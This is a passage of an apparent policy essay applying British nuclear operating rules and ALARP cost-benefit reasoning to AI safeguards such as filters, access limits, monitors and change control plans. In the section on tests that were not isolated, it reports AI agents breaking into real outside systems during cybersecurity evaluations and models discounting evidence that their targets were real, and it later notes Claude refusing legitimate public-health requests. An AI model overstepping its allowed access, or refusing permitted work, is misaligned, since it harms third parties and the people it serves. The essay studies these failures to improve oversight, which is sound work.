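Replication and the code differ most in how they treat improvements. The code's comparison tests only whether the new model is riskier than the old one. Suppose a developer has learned since the last release that an inexpensive filter would stop half of the remaining attempts at misuse. It could leave the filter out and still pass, because the new model would be no riskier than its predecessor. Under ALARP, a dutyholder in the same position would have to add the filter or show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

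## Operating limits and usage policies

A safety case protects people only while its assumptions remain true. A nuclear plant's operator turns these assumptions into operating rules that staff can check and must follow. AI developers have similar measures. Access restrictions and filters limit what users can do, while usage policies rely on users to keep their promise to follow them.

### What operating rules do

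Licence Condition 23 requires the operator of a British nuclear site to identify the limits and conditions that keep the plant safe. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, a guide for inspectors reissued in May 2026, explains how operators should derive them. A limit is a value, such as a temperature, that must stay within a range. A condition concerns the state of the plant, such as which pumps must be available. The requirement covers every limit the safety case depends on, even one the operator has never labelled as a rule.

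Trimble (2004), in *Control of Operations in the Nuclear Industry*, compares the edge of the safe envelope to a fence above a slope. The safety analysis covers only the area inside the fence. An operator who wants to move the fence closer to the slope must first do more analysis, which may reveal a gentle incline or a cliff.

The plant normally runs some way back from the fence, so that its safety measures have time to work. Suppose that analysts have shown that a tank of radioactive liquid, which heats itself, is safe up to 90°C. If the cooling fails, the liquid warms by 2°C a minute, and the backup cooling takes five minutes to start. The highest safe starting temperature is:

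90 − (2 × 5) = 80°C

If the thermometer can read 2°C too low, the operating rule should allow no more than 78°C on the display.

ONR describes six types of rule, many of which overlap. The examples for the pump assistant are only suggestions.

| Type | At a nuclear plant | For the pump assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | The highest permitted coolant temperature | The highest permitted share of searches that return the wrong manual |
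| Operational | How many pumps must be available and how many staff on shift | Which filters must be running |
| Protective | The temperature at which the reactor shuts down automatically | The risk score at which a filter blocks an answer |
| Time-based | How long a pump may be out of service | How often the software firm repeats its tests |
| Theoretical | The temperature at which the metal around the fuel melts | The length of input beyond which the model starts to miss instructions |
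| Underlying assumption | How often staff carry out a risky task | Who uses the assistant, and for which equipment |

### How ONR judges a rule

Most of the important rules come from design basis analysis. Others come from studying rarer accidents or from engineers' evidence about particular equipment. ONR expects a clear link, which it calls a "golden thread", between each rule and the safety case. Inspectors should question a rule that rests only on a management decision and challenge one that serves a commercial target.

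A rule should state a limit, such as the maximum number of cans in a cabinet. An instruction tells staff what to do to keep to that limit, such as how to move cans in and out. The rule should also use quantities that staff can measure. A reactor's safety case may depend on the heat flowing through the surface of the fuel, which operators cannot read from a gauge, so the rule should if possible give pressures and temperatures instead. A rule's wording should be simple and exact, without qualifiers such as "approximately".

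The operator must also allow for measurement errors and delays, or the instruments may show that the plant is within its limits when it is not. Staff need a programme of checks, called surveillance, to confirm that each rule is still being met, and ONR wants continuous checks where reasonably practicable. Trimble saw no point in a rule if staff could show compliance only by a calculation after the event, but ONR's current guidance accepts retrospective checks if the safety case justifies them.

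Trimble adds that staff who find they have broken a rule should have a way to return the plant to a safe state, and that the operator has written a bad rule if its wording is so tight that staff often break it without affecting safety.

An operator that complies with every rule must still look for reasonably practicable ways to reduce risks further, so compliance alone does not show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

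### One, two and four canisters

ONR illustrates the use of margins with a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. Too much plutonium in one place could start a nuclear chain reaction. In the example, analysis shows that the glovebox can safely hold four plutonium canisters, but nobody can show that a fifth would be safe.

The safety limit for the glovebox is four canisters, the largest number shown to be safe, but the operator does not allow staff to use four. If the work requires only one canister at a time, the limit for normal operation is one. The design basis limit is two, so safety measures must prevent anyone from adding a third. A worker who brings in a second canister has broken a rule, but the glovebox still holds two fewer than the safety limit.

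ONR would usually rank the one-canister rule and the measures that keep out extra canisters highest, because they provide most of the protection. The four-canister limit may rank lower, since staff should almost never come near it. If the analysis could justify only two canisters, the design basis limit and the safety limit would both be two, and the operator would have to show that it still had enough protection.

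The software firm could set limits for the pump assistant in the same way. Suppose the assistant can take cooling pumps out of service for maintenance, and engineers have shown that the chemical works is safe with up to four pumps out. The firm might let the assistant take out one at a time. The plant's control system would separately reject any order that left more than two out of service. This second limit has to be in the control system because the model could ignore a limit written in its instructions.

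### Three pumps out of four

Some departures from normal operation are safe for a short time. British nuclear power stations generally handle these through technical specifications, a format that came from the United States with the Sizewell B reactor. These specifications state in advance how far the plant may depart from its normal limits, for how long, and what staff must do meanwhile.

In ONR's example, a reactor normally needs all four of its emergency feed pumps. For planned maintenance, the specification might allow three for perhaps 24 hours, with a cap on power or extra checks on other systems. It might allow two for a shorter period. If staff cannot restore the pumps in time, they must carry out a controlled shutdown. The specification allows this time because an immediate shutdown has its own risks, including sudden changes in the plant and a heavier workload for operators.

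A developer could write similar rules for its filters. If one of two filters failed, the service might continue for an hour while refusing all questions about laboratory biology, then shut down until engineers repaired the filter. Without such a rule, staff would have to choose under pressure between running the model with less protection and disconnecting every customer. The time limit matters because temporary arrangements tend to last. ONR tells inspectors to look for "temporary" rules that have been in place for a long time and ask why.

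### AI controls under the same tests

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts: prohibitions that apply to everyone, requirements for uses with a higher risk of harming people, and guidelines for certain products, such as agents and services for children. It does not ban whole industries, so a chemical company can use Claude if it follows the rules. An Anthropic team monitors use and enforces the policy. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, describes a similar arrangement that combines automated detection, human review and reports from users.

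These policies are only one kind of control. The table applies ONR's main tests to six kinds, and the entries are rough judgements.

| Control | Linked to safety evidence? | Measurable? | Has a margin? | Under surveillance? | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | For some uses | Rarely, because it depends on purpose | Seldom | On most hosted services | The user's promise, backed by monitoring |
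| Rate limit | Seldom, if the developer sets it for cost or capacity | Yes | Easy to add | Continuously | Software, though a user may open several accounts |
| Identity check or restricted access | Often, for the strongest models | Identity yes, intentions no | Possible, by admitting fewer people | Mainly when the user joins | A barrier to entry, then the user's promise |
| Tool permission | If the deployer has analysed the possible harm | Yes | Easy to add | Yes, through logs | Software outside the model |
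| Filter | Often | Yes, as an error rate on test requests | Possible, by blocking more | While someone else runs the model | Software that sometimes fails |
| Open-weight licence | Seldom | Rarely | No | No | The user's promise |

Tool permissions come closest to operating rules because a deployer can check them without judging anyone's motives. For example, the deployer can count the pumps that an assistant has taken out of service or list the computers it may contact. Rate limits are also easy to measure, but they usually lack a link to a safety analysis. A deployer can rely on a limit of 1,000 requests an hour to protect people only if someone has shown that the harm in question takes more requests than that.

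Under restricted access, the developer chooses who can use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make its Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work, and it later gave access to government partners. Restricting access keeps the model away from most people who might misuse it, but the developer still needs monitoring to tell whether staff at an approved organisation are defending systems or attacking them.

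Developers can measure filters' error rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested filters against 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Those filters are now old, and people invent new attacks, so the figures are weak evidence about today's services. A developer could still base an operating rule on such a measurement by setting the highest acceptable failure rate, repeating the test every week with new attacks, and restricting the model if the rate exceeds that limit.

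A limit needs a stated response for when someone exceeds it. METR found that all twelve company safety policies it examined in December 2025 included safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release.

Licences for published weights are the weakest controls in the table. The policy attached to Meta's Llama 3.1 bans using the model to operate heavy machinery or critical infrastructure. Meta could sue a company it caught doing so, but it cannot see what happens on that company's computers. The standard MIT licence, under which DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, does not restrict use. A developer should therefore give a licence term almost no credit in a safety case for severe misuse, since the people most likely to cause that harm are unlikely to comply with it.

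### Whether access terms are real limits

Supporters of access terms can point out that many nuclear operating rules also depend on people following them. A worker may be physically able to carry a second canister to the glovebox, but the rule against it is useful because staff can count canisters, somebody is responsible for counting them, and there are further measures if the count is wrong. A hosted AI service can also have checks, people responsible for them and further measures. Every request passes through computers that the developer or a partner controls, so they can look for forbidden uses, slow an account down, ask for more information or cut off access. Few equipment makers can watch their products in use or stop them remotely.

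The main objection to comparing usage policies with operating limits is that nobody can measure a user's purpose as they can measure temperature. Trimble describes a standard rule at nuclear chemical plants that restricts the feedstock, because the rest of the safety analysis depends on what enters the plant. A usage policy does a similar job for a model. A chemist can sample the feedstock, but a developer sees only what the user chooses to write. A security engineer checking an employer's network and a criminal attacking it may send the same request. The criminal can also lie, or divide the work into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts.

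Even a good detector would make many mistakes, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a service's million accounts belong to people planning serious harm. The detector flags 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

Correctly flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Wrongly flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts would belong to someone planning harm. Cutting off every flagged account would disconnect nearly 10,000 honest customers, so people have to review the flags, and misuse can continue while they do. Another five dangerous accounts would not be flagged at all.

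The objection is right about purpose, but ONR's advice on measurable rules offers a partial solution. When operators cannot read the heat flow at the fuel's surface, they follow limits on temperature and pressure that keep it within its limit. A developer could replace "do not attack other people's systems" with a rule that the model's tools may contact only computers whose owners have given permission. The wider ban can remain in the contract, but the safety case should rely mainly on the narrower rule, which someone can check.

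Many kinds of harm have no such substitute, including the phishing emails that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. For these, the developer would have to treat monitoring as an imperfect safety measure with an estimated failure rate and look elsewhere for further measures.

### Tests that were not isolated

Isolation is much easier to check than purpose, yet it failed in several cybersecurity tests in 2026. Developers run these tests to learn how well a model can attack computer systems. The tests are safe only if the model can't reach anything except practice targets.

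Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In July, OpenAI agents in another evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

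"The test has no connection to outside systems" would make a good operating rule because it is clear, engineers can measure it, and the safety of the whole exercise depends on it. Surveillance failed, because whatever checks the companies had made did not reveal the problem in time to prevent the break-ins. In ONR's terms this was an unrevealed breach, meaning that everything appeared to comply although the safety case was no longer valid. ONR considers how long a breach went undiscovered when it decides how seriously to treat it. Doing the same for AI would be sensible, since hundreds of agents can do a great deal in an hour.

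Anthropic's account also suggests that a developer should not rely on the model to notice a failed barrier. The company's models saw evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and continued their tasks. Telling a model that it is in a simulation may make this worse, because the model then has a reason to treat a real target as a practice one.

ONR's approach to chain reactions would have been useful here. Where practicable, operators independently limit two things, such as the amount of plutonium and the amount of material that slows neutrons, so that one mistake cannot cause an accident. A developer could block outside connections and have a separate system, managed by different people, stop the test at the first attempt to contact an unlisted computer. Before each test, staff could try to reach the internet from inside and confirm that they can't. These measures cost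 little compared with running hundreds of agents.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Everyone wanted to keep the condition involved in the isolation failures. In its dispute with Anthropic, however, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rejected the limits Anthropic set as its supplier.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, from March 2025. Its usage policy allowed some things the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's requests, or alter or shut down a model after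 delivering it. A monitoring tool scored requests for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and set a deadline of 27 February 2026. That day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk.

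The department made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, one for each law. On 27 August, the district court in California struck down the designation under one of the laws, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judgment left the department free to choose another supplier, and Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that the department planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

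On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

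Neither case depended on whether the two prohibited uses were safe. As operating rules, the limits had both technical and non-technical grounds. Amodei wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which is the kind of link to evidence ONR looks for. The company also said that dropping them would contradict its values. That may be a good reason to turn down a customer, but it is not evidence about how the model behaves. The surveillance limit rested partly on Anthropic's view that existing law had not kept up with AI, which no test of the model could settle.

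The department had a reasonable point about who decides. In the British nuclear system, the operator owns the safety case and sets the rules, and the designer has no veto. But an operator who changes an operating limit has to do the analysis first. A use can be lawful even if the model can't do it safely. The department and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before approving it, so they could also have tested its reliability for autonomous weapons.

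The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed one. The feed-pump example suggests that it would have been better to agree in advance which departures were acceptable, for how long and with what extra safeguards, so that nobody had to negotiate during an operation.

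The appeals court's majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Anthropic could not switch off the department's copy, according to the evidence before the District Court, but a model can also stop helping because of its training or filters. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because limits that suited the general public also blocked specialists with a legitimate need. Anthropic and its partners later resolved the problem.

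The power to cut off a customer therefore creates its own risk, and a safety case that relies on that power has to cover what happens after a suspension. If the developer suspends the software firm's account while a fitter is halfway through isolating a pump, the fitter needs another way to finish safely. The chemical company could keep a printed isolation procedure beside each pump for almost nothing.

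## Weighing cost against risk when models and prices change

A printed isolation procedure costs so little that nobody needs to calculate whether it is justified. Checking every answer a model gives can cost millions of pounds a year, so a developer may want to argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. At a nuclear plant, the cost and the risk usually change slowly. For an AI model, the price of a safeguard, the number of users and the harm the model could do can all change within months, so a developer who rightly refuses a measure in January may need to adopt it by June.

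### The Sizewell B factors

The usual figures for how far a cost must exceed the benefit come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. According to ONR, John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. He suggested about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. A dutyholder must therefore adopt a measure that averts £1 million of expected harm unless it costs more than £2 million at a factor of two, or £10 million at a factor of ten.

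HSE treats these figures as rules of thumb. Its inspectors judge each case separately and expect a dutyholder to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is higher.

To use the factors, an analyst multiplies the likelihood of an accident by a financial value for the harm, often including clean-up costs, and compares the result with the cost of the measure. HSE discounts future costs by 3.5% a year. That rate matters for a power station that will run for decades, but it is very small compared with the price changes in AI.

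Such a calculation can only support an ALARP argument, and ONR does not let it justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. A dutyholder also cannot use it to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is at least as good. If a safeguard becomes cheap enough for most developers to adopt, it may become good practice, and the remaining developers could then no longer use such a calculation to justify refusing it.

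Expected harm is the least certain number for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls AI risk estimates "highly unreliable". HSE's remedy for uncertain inputs is a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose the harm a measure averts could be between £100,000 and £10 million a year. At a factor of 10, the most the developer would have to spend is between £1 million and £100 million. The burden of proof is on the developer, who could not use so wide a range to show that a £26 million measure was grossly disproportionate.

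### Whose costs count

A dutyholder can count the costs of buying a measure, installing it and training staff, as well as lost profit, but only the extra cost that the measure causes. If a power station fits new equipment during a shutdown that was due anyway, the operator cannot count the cost of the whole shutdown. The dutyholder must exclude costs and risks outside its own undertaking, except for outside risks that it can act to reduce, which it must consider.

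Suppose a new filter makes the pump assistant slower. The developer can count the computing cost and any profit it loses when customers leave, but not the fitters' wasted time, because the chemical company pays for that. The rule therefore makes it harder for the developer to refuse the filter. It would probably also prevent the developer from citing its model's benefits to science or the economy, since ONR says it has no authority to weigh national needs such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on".

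The same rule could leave nobody obliged to reduce a risk. Suppose 1,000 software firms use the model, and each firm's product causes £1,000 of expected harm a year. A firm could prevent this with its own monitor for £20,000 a year, but that is 20 times the benefit, so no firm would have to buy one. The developer could protect all the firms' customers with one monitor for £2 million a year. That is only twice the £1 million of harm it would prevent, so at a factor of 10 the developer would have to run it.

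This works only if the harm counts in the developer's comparison. ONR's wording suggests that it should, because the developer can act to reduce it. But a developer might persuade a court that accidents with a customer's product are outside its undertaking, and then nobody would have to provide the monitor. ONR can consider risks on another company's site when it makes its own decisions, but no British regulator has a similar role for AI models.

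The fitter bears the risk of injury but has little power to reduce it. The developer, the software firm and the chemical company should each count that injury in full when deciding how to prevent it. If each counted only a third of it, all three might reject measures that the full harm would justify.

### A monitor that gets cheaper

Suppose a developer could have a second model check every answer before a user sees it. The checks would cost £26 million a year and avert £1 million of expected harm. That is 26 times the benefit, so the developer could refuse them even if it were required to adopt any safety measure costing up to 10 times its benefit.

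Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If the monitor's cost fell at the same rate, a year later it would be:

£26 million ÷ 13 = £2 million

The developer would now have to run the monitor. Its cost would have fallen below £10 million after about four and a half months, so a developer that repeated the calculation only once a year would have gone without a required safeguard for more than seven months.

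The 13-fold rate describes the price of a benchmark score, not of a safeguard. Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, for example, fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If models could already do a monitor's job two years ago, the monitor's price would probably fall at the slower rate. Even at that rate, it would cost only £5.5 million after a year, so the developer would have to run it.

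Other estimates of how fast prices fall range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance, according to figures cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted list prices fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all in the last six months. Zhu's data did not establish that the price of a completed task fell. At 40% a year, the monitor would still cost £15.6 million after one year, and the developer could refuse it for nearly two years.

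The estimates differ partly because Zhu measured prices across the whole range of models on sale, while Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could reach a given score. A developer choosing a monitor can also pick the cheapest model that is good enough, which makes the faster rate somewhat more relevant. But people must investigate the monitor's alarms, and their pay does not fall 13-fold. If half the original £26 million went on staff, the total after a year would be £14 million (£13 million for staff and £1 million for computing), and the developer could still refuse the monitor. A developer should therefore get a new quotation for the specific safeguard rather than apply an average rate of price decline.

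### More users and more capable models

The number of users can also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although some of that money pays for training rather than serving users. The table assumes faster growth, with use rising tenfold and the monitor's computing cost rising with it.

| What changes in a year | Cost of monitor | Harm averted | Cost ÷ harm | At a factor of 10 |
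|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £26m | £1m | 26 | May refuse |
| Price falls 13-fold | £2m | £1m | 2 | Must adopt |
| Price falls 13-fold, use and harm grow tenfold | £20m | £10m | 2 | Must adopt |
| Price falls 13-fold, use grows tenfold, harm does not grow | £20m | £1m | 20 | May refuse |
| Price stays the same, a more capable model could do five times the harm | £26m | £5m | 5.2 | Must adopt |

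Growth in use does not change the balance between cost and harm if both grow in proportion. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary mistakes, since ten times as many fitters will receive about ten times as many wrong answers, but less so for severe misuse. If the few people who want to build a weapon already have accounts, ten times as many office workers will raise the cost of monitoring but barely increase the harm it averts. The developer might then have to check only the fraction of requests that look suspicious, and would need to weigh the cost of that narrower measure against the harm it averts too.

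A capability gain can make the monitor compulsory even if its price never falls. The gain may also raise the disproportion factor, so a moderately more dangerous model can justify much more expensive safeguards. If the risk to the public is low at first and the monitor would avert £1 million of harm, a factor of two would oblige the developer to spend up to £2 million. If the updated model makes the risk high and raises the averted harm to £5 million, the factor becomes 10 and the limit rises to £50 million.

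Developers can hide part of this increase by their choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many of them measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the models already available. If that baseline keeps moving, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. A developer might say that its monitor averts only £100,000 of harm, because most misusers would switch to a rival's model. If every developer said the same, they could all decline to use a monitor. ONR's rule about the dutyholder's own undertaking gives a reason to reject this argument. Each developer should count the harm done with its own model, even if misusers would otherwise switch to a rival's, because the rival is responsible for preventing harm done with its model.

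### Waiting for the next version

A developer may accept that a safeguard is worth having but argue that it can wait for the next model because the current one will soon be replaced. Nuclear operators make similar arguments about old plants and short periods of raised risk.

ONR may accept that an operator need not improve a plant near the end of its life, but only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away. The remaining life must also be short compared with the plant's design life, and the risk must stay out of the unacceptable range. ONR typically rejects the argument that decommissioning should be delayed because discounting makes it cost less later.

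For short periods of raised risk, ONR's draft safety assessment principles say that brevity cannot be the only justification. The operator should watch the plant more closely, have a way to reverse the situation, and consider temporary extra protection. Inspectors should be cautious if the operator keeps extending the period. The operator should not rely on averaging the risk over a longer time either. If a failed filter made a model 100 times as dangerous for one day, the average risk for the year would rise by only 27%:

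(364 × 1 + 1 × 100) ÷ 365 ≈ 1.27

That figure would be no comfort to anyone harmed on the day.

These rules suit AI models well once the periods are shortened. Suppose adding a safeguard to the current version would cost £1 million and prevent £1 million of harm a year. If the version has three months left, the safeguard would prevent £250,000 of harm, so its cost is four times its benefit. If the developer may refuse only when the cost is more than 10 times the benefit, it must add the safeguard. With one month left, the cost is 12 times the benefit and the developer may refuse.

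The refusal is sound only if the next version has the safeguard. Otherwise, a developer that releases a new version every month could make the same argument each time and never add the safeguard. If the developer can carry the safeguard over to each new version, it should compare the £1 million with the harm over the whole life of the service. If it would have to rebuild the safeguard every month, at £12 million a year, the cost might be grossly disproportionate, but the developer would then have to explain why it could not release new versions less often.

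A developer might also want to wait because the safeguard will be cheaper next year. That isn't a reason to delay a running cost, since next year's price doesn't affect what protection costs this year. It is a stronger reason to delay a single purchase. Suppose that a system costs £8 million now, would cost £600,000 in a year, and averts £1 million of harm a year. Waiting saves £7.4 million and allows £1 million of harm. The saving is 7.4 times the harm, which would justify the wait at a factor of three but not at a factor of 10. Even when waiting is justified, ONR points out in its guidance that a simple measure can often reduce the risk quickly while the dutyholder prepares a fuller one.

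### Delay, rollback and withdrawal

Delaying an unreleased model is usually the safest option. If a model is already in service, its developer can return to an earlier version or withdraw it. The developer of a hosted model can do either much faster than a nuclear operator can rebuild a plant, so it would need a good reason to leave these options out of the comparison.

Suppose an update makes a model give dangerous maintenance advice, and engineers need two weeks to correct it. The figures below cover those two weeks.

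| Option | Cost to developer | Harm averted | Cost ÷ harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | £60m | £4m | 15 |
| Return to the previous version | £10m | £3.6m | 2.8 |
| Block maintenance questions | £3m | £2.4m | 1.25 |

At a factor of 10, the developer does not have to withdraw the model but must return to the previous version. It cannot block maintenance questions instead just because that option has the best ratio. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* judges every option against the same baseline and does not allow a dutyholder to pick a less protective option because it is much cheaper.

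The developer must also estimate the costs fairly. Returning to the previous version costs only the profit that the newer version would have added, not the model's whole income. A two-week delay to a launch costs little if most customers will buy two weeks later. The developer must estimate the risks just as carefully, because the older version may have faults that the update corrected.

If lost profit counts as a cost, the developer of a more profitable model has a stronger case against withdrawing it than the developer of a less profitable model that could do the same harm. A struggling developer cannot argue that it lacks the money to reduce a risk, because affordability does not count. ONR's rule that cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk limits the advantage of profitable models, but nobody has yet decided which AI risks are intolerable.

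### An attempt to quantify the comparison

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply ALARP arithmetic to a machine learning model. The researchers, from HSE, the Alan Turing Institute and three universities, define model risk as the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. For each true situation, they multiply the probability of each output by the cost of the decision that follows, then add up the results.

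Their example is a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compare three methods: a human inspector examines every image, the model decides alone, or the model passes suspected serious defects to an inspector. They assume the inspector never makes a mistake. An inspection costs £350, and an undetected defect may cause a leak or a rupture.

The researchers tested the model on 246 images. It missed two of 64 cracks and none of the 60 welds with "lack of penetration", where the metal had not fused right through. Sixty successes do not prove that the model never fails, so the method still assigns a 1 in 64 chance that it will classify such a weld as sound. Because an average failure costs about £97,500, that chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each of these welds.

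This treatment of uncertainty is the best part of the paper, because it shows what further testing is worth. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because test results would be unlikely to change the choice of method. A developer could likewise focus its tests on questions where a different result would change its decision.

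The paper is weaker as an account of ALARP. It says that model risk is ALARP at the point where further checks cost more than they save, which leaves out gross disproportion. It also adds safety harm and ordinary business costs together, so that savings on inspection can cancel out extra failures. Suppose that a project has 1,000 welds, of which 100 are cracked. Using the paper's figures, the expected totals are:

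Human inspection: £450,000

Model with an inspector for suspected serious defects: about £384,000

Under the paper's rule, the company would use the model. But the second total includes about £215,000 for failures at cracks that the model missed. Without that amount, using the model costs about £169,000, so inspecting every weld costs an extra £281,000 and averts £215,000 of harm. The ratio of cost to harm averted is 1.3, far below even the lowest Sizewell B factor. Under the gross disproportion test, the company would therefore have to keep inspecting every weld.

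The method would also be hard to extend to a general-purpose model. The weld model has four possible outputs, and each leads to a known decision with a known price. The pump assistant is closer to this than most products because the software firm could sort the assistant's wrong answers by the injuries they might cause, but nobody could do the same for every use of the underlying model.

Di Francesco and colleagues accept that retraining a model may change which method is best, and that the company should then review its safety case. Frequent retraining also lowers the value they would calculate for testing each version, because each version examines fewer welds before the company replaces it. Perfect test results are worth 100 times as much for a version that examines 10,000 defective welds as for one that examines 100. A developer that replaced its model every week could therefore calculate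 that thorough testing was never worth the money.

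## Approving a range of changes in advance

A developer that updates a model every few weeks can't easily write a new safety case each time. It could instead write one case covering every version that stays within stated limits. Nuclear operators do something similar when they analyse a fault from the worst state their rules permit. American medical device rules and the EU's AI Act also allow companies to plan some changes before they sell a product.

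### Bounding cases

A bounding case is an analysis of the worst permitted configuration. If that configuration is acceptable, so are all the others, and nobody has to analyse them separately. An engineer who has shown that a lift is safe with eight heavy passengers does not need to repeat the work for seven.

The saving can be large. Suppose that the pump assistant may run on any of three model versions, with four filter settings, five sets of tools and ten versions of its instructions. The number of possible configurations is:

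3 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 600

If the software firm knows the worst choice for each item, whatever the other settings, it can test one configuration instead of 600.

The method works only if someone can tell which configuration is worst. That is easy for a lift, because more passengers always put more load on the cable. For an AI model, the worst configuration depends on the hazard. The most capable version is probably the worst for misuse, while the least capable may give the worst advice about pumps. The developer can therefore prepare a separate bounding case for each hazard.

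Interactions between settings are harder to handle. An instruction to be brief might be harmless with one model version but make another leave out the reminder to isolate the pump. If the worst instruction depends on the version, the firm has to test all 30 combinations of instruction and version, and more if other settings also interact.

The capability buffers that Buhl and colleagues propose are close to a bounding case. One buffer, for a hypothetical model pretrained with 10²⁶ computing operations, allows for further training with about a tenth as many. The developer extrapolates from past trends to estimate how capable the model could become, then argues that even a model that capable would be safe. The developer must assume that a model becomes more dangerous the more it is trained. That is reasonable for a skill such as hacking, but not for refusals, which even brief fine-tuning can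 weaken.

### The FDA's change control plans

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, suggested that manufacturers could agree future changes to AI devices with it in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan". Congress later gave these plans a basis in law for all types of medical device. The FDA's current guidance on plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025.

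A manufacturer submits its plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application. The table shows the three parts of a plan, with suggestions for the pump assistant.

| Part | What the manufacturer provides | What the pump assistant's plan might contain |
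|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it must achieve | Retraining the search tool on new manuals, with the wrong manual in at most 0.1% of searches |
| Modification protocol | The methods for handling data, retraining, testing and installing each change | Tests on pump questions with known answers, and a way to restore the old version |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | The risk that the tool returns a new manual for an old pump |

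Before making a change, the manufacturer checks that the plan lists it and that the work followed the agreed methods and met the performance targets. If so, it records the change and goes ahead. Otherwise it follows the ordinary rules, which usually means a new application, according to a webinar by FDA staff. Retraining that misses its target therefore falls under the ordinary rules even if the plan lists it.

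The permitted range is narrow. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) explains that a change must stay within the device's intended use, and generally within the medical conditions and patients the device is meant for, though the FDA leaves some "wiggle room". For example, a plan might let a device accept images from another make of scanner. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes the 2024 draft for all devices, in which the FDA asks for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

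An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised for sale in February 2020 with a change control plan. The software helps medical staff without specialist training to position an ultrasound probe and take usable pictures of the heart. Retraining might make its guidance much better, but every version does the same job, and a heart specialist can judge each one by the quality of the pictures.

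The FDA also prevents manufacturers from using a plan to gradually change the standard. A manufacturer can get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but if the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must be with the version from before those changes. A manufacturer that significantly alters a device outside the plan must also have the plan authorised again.

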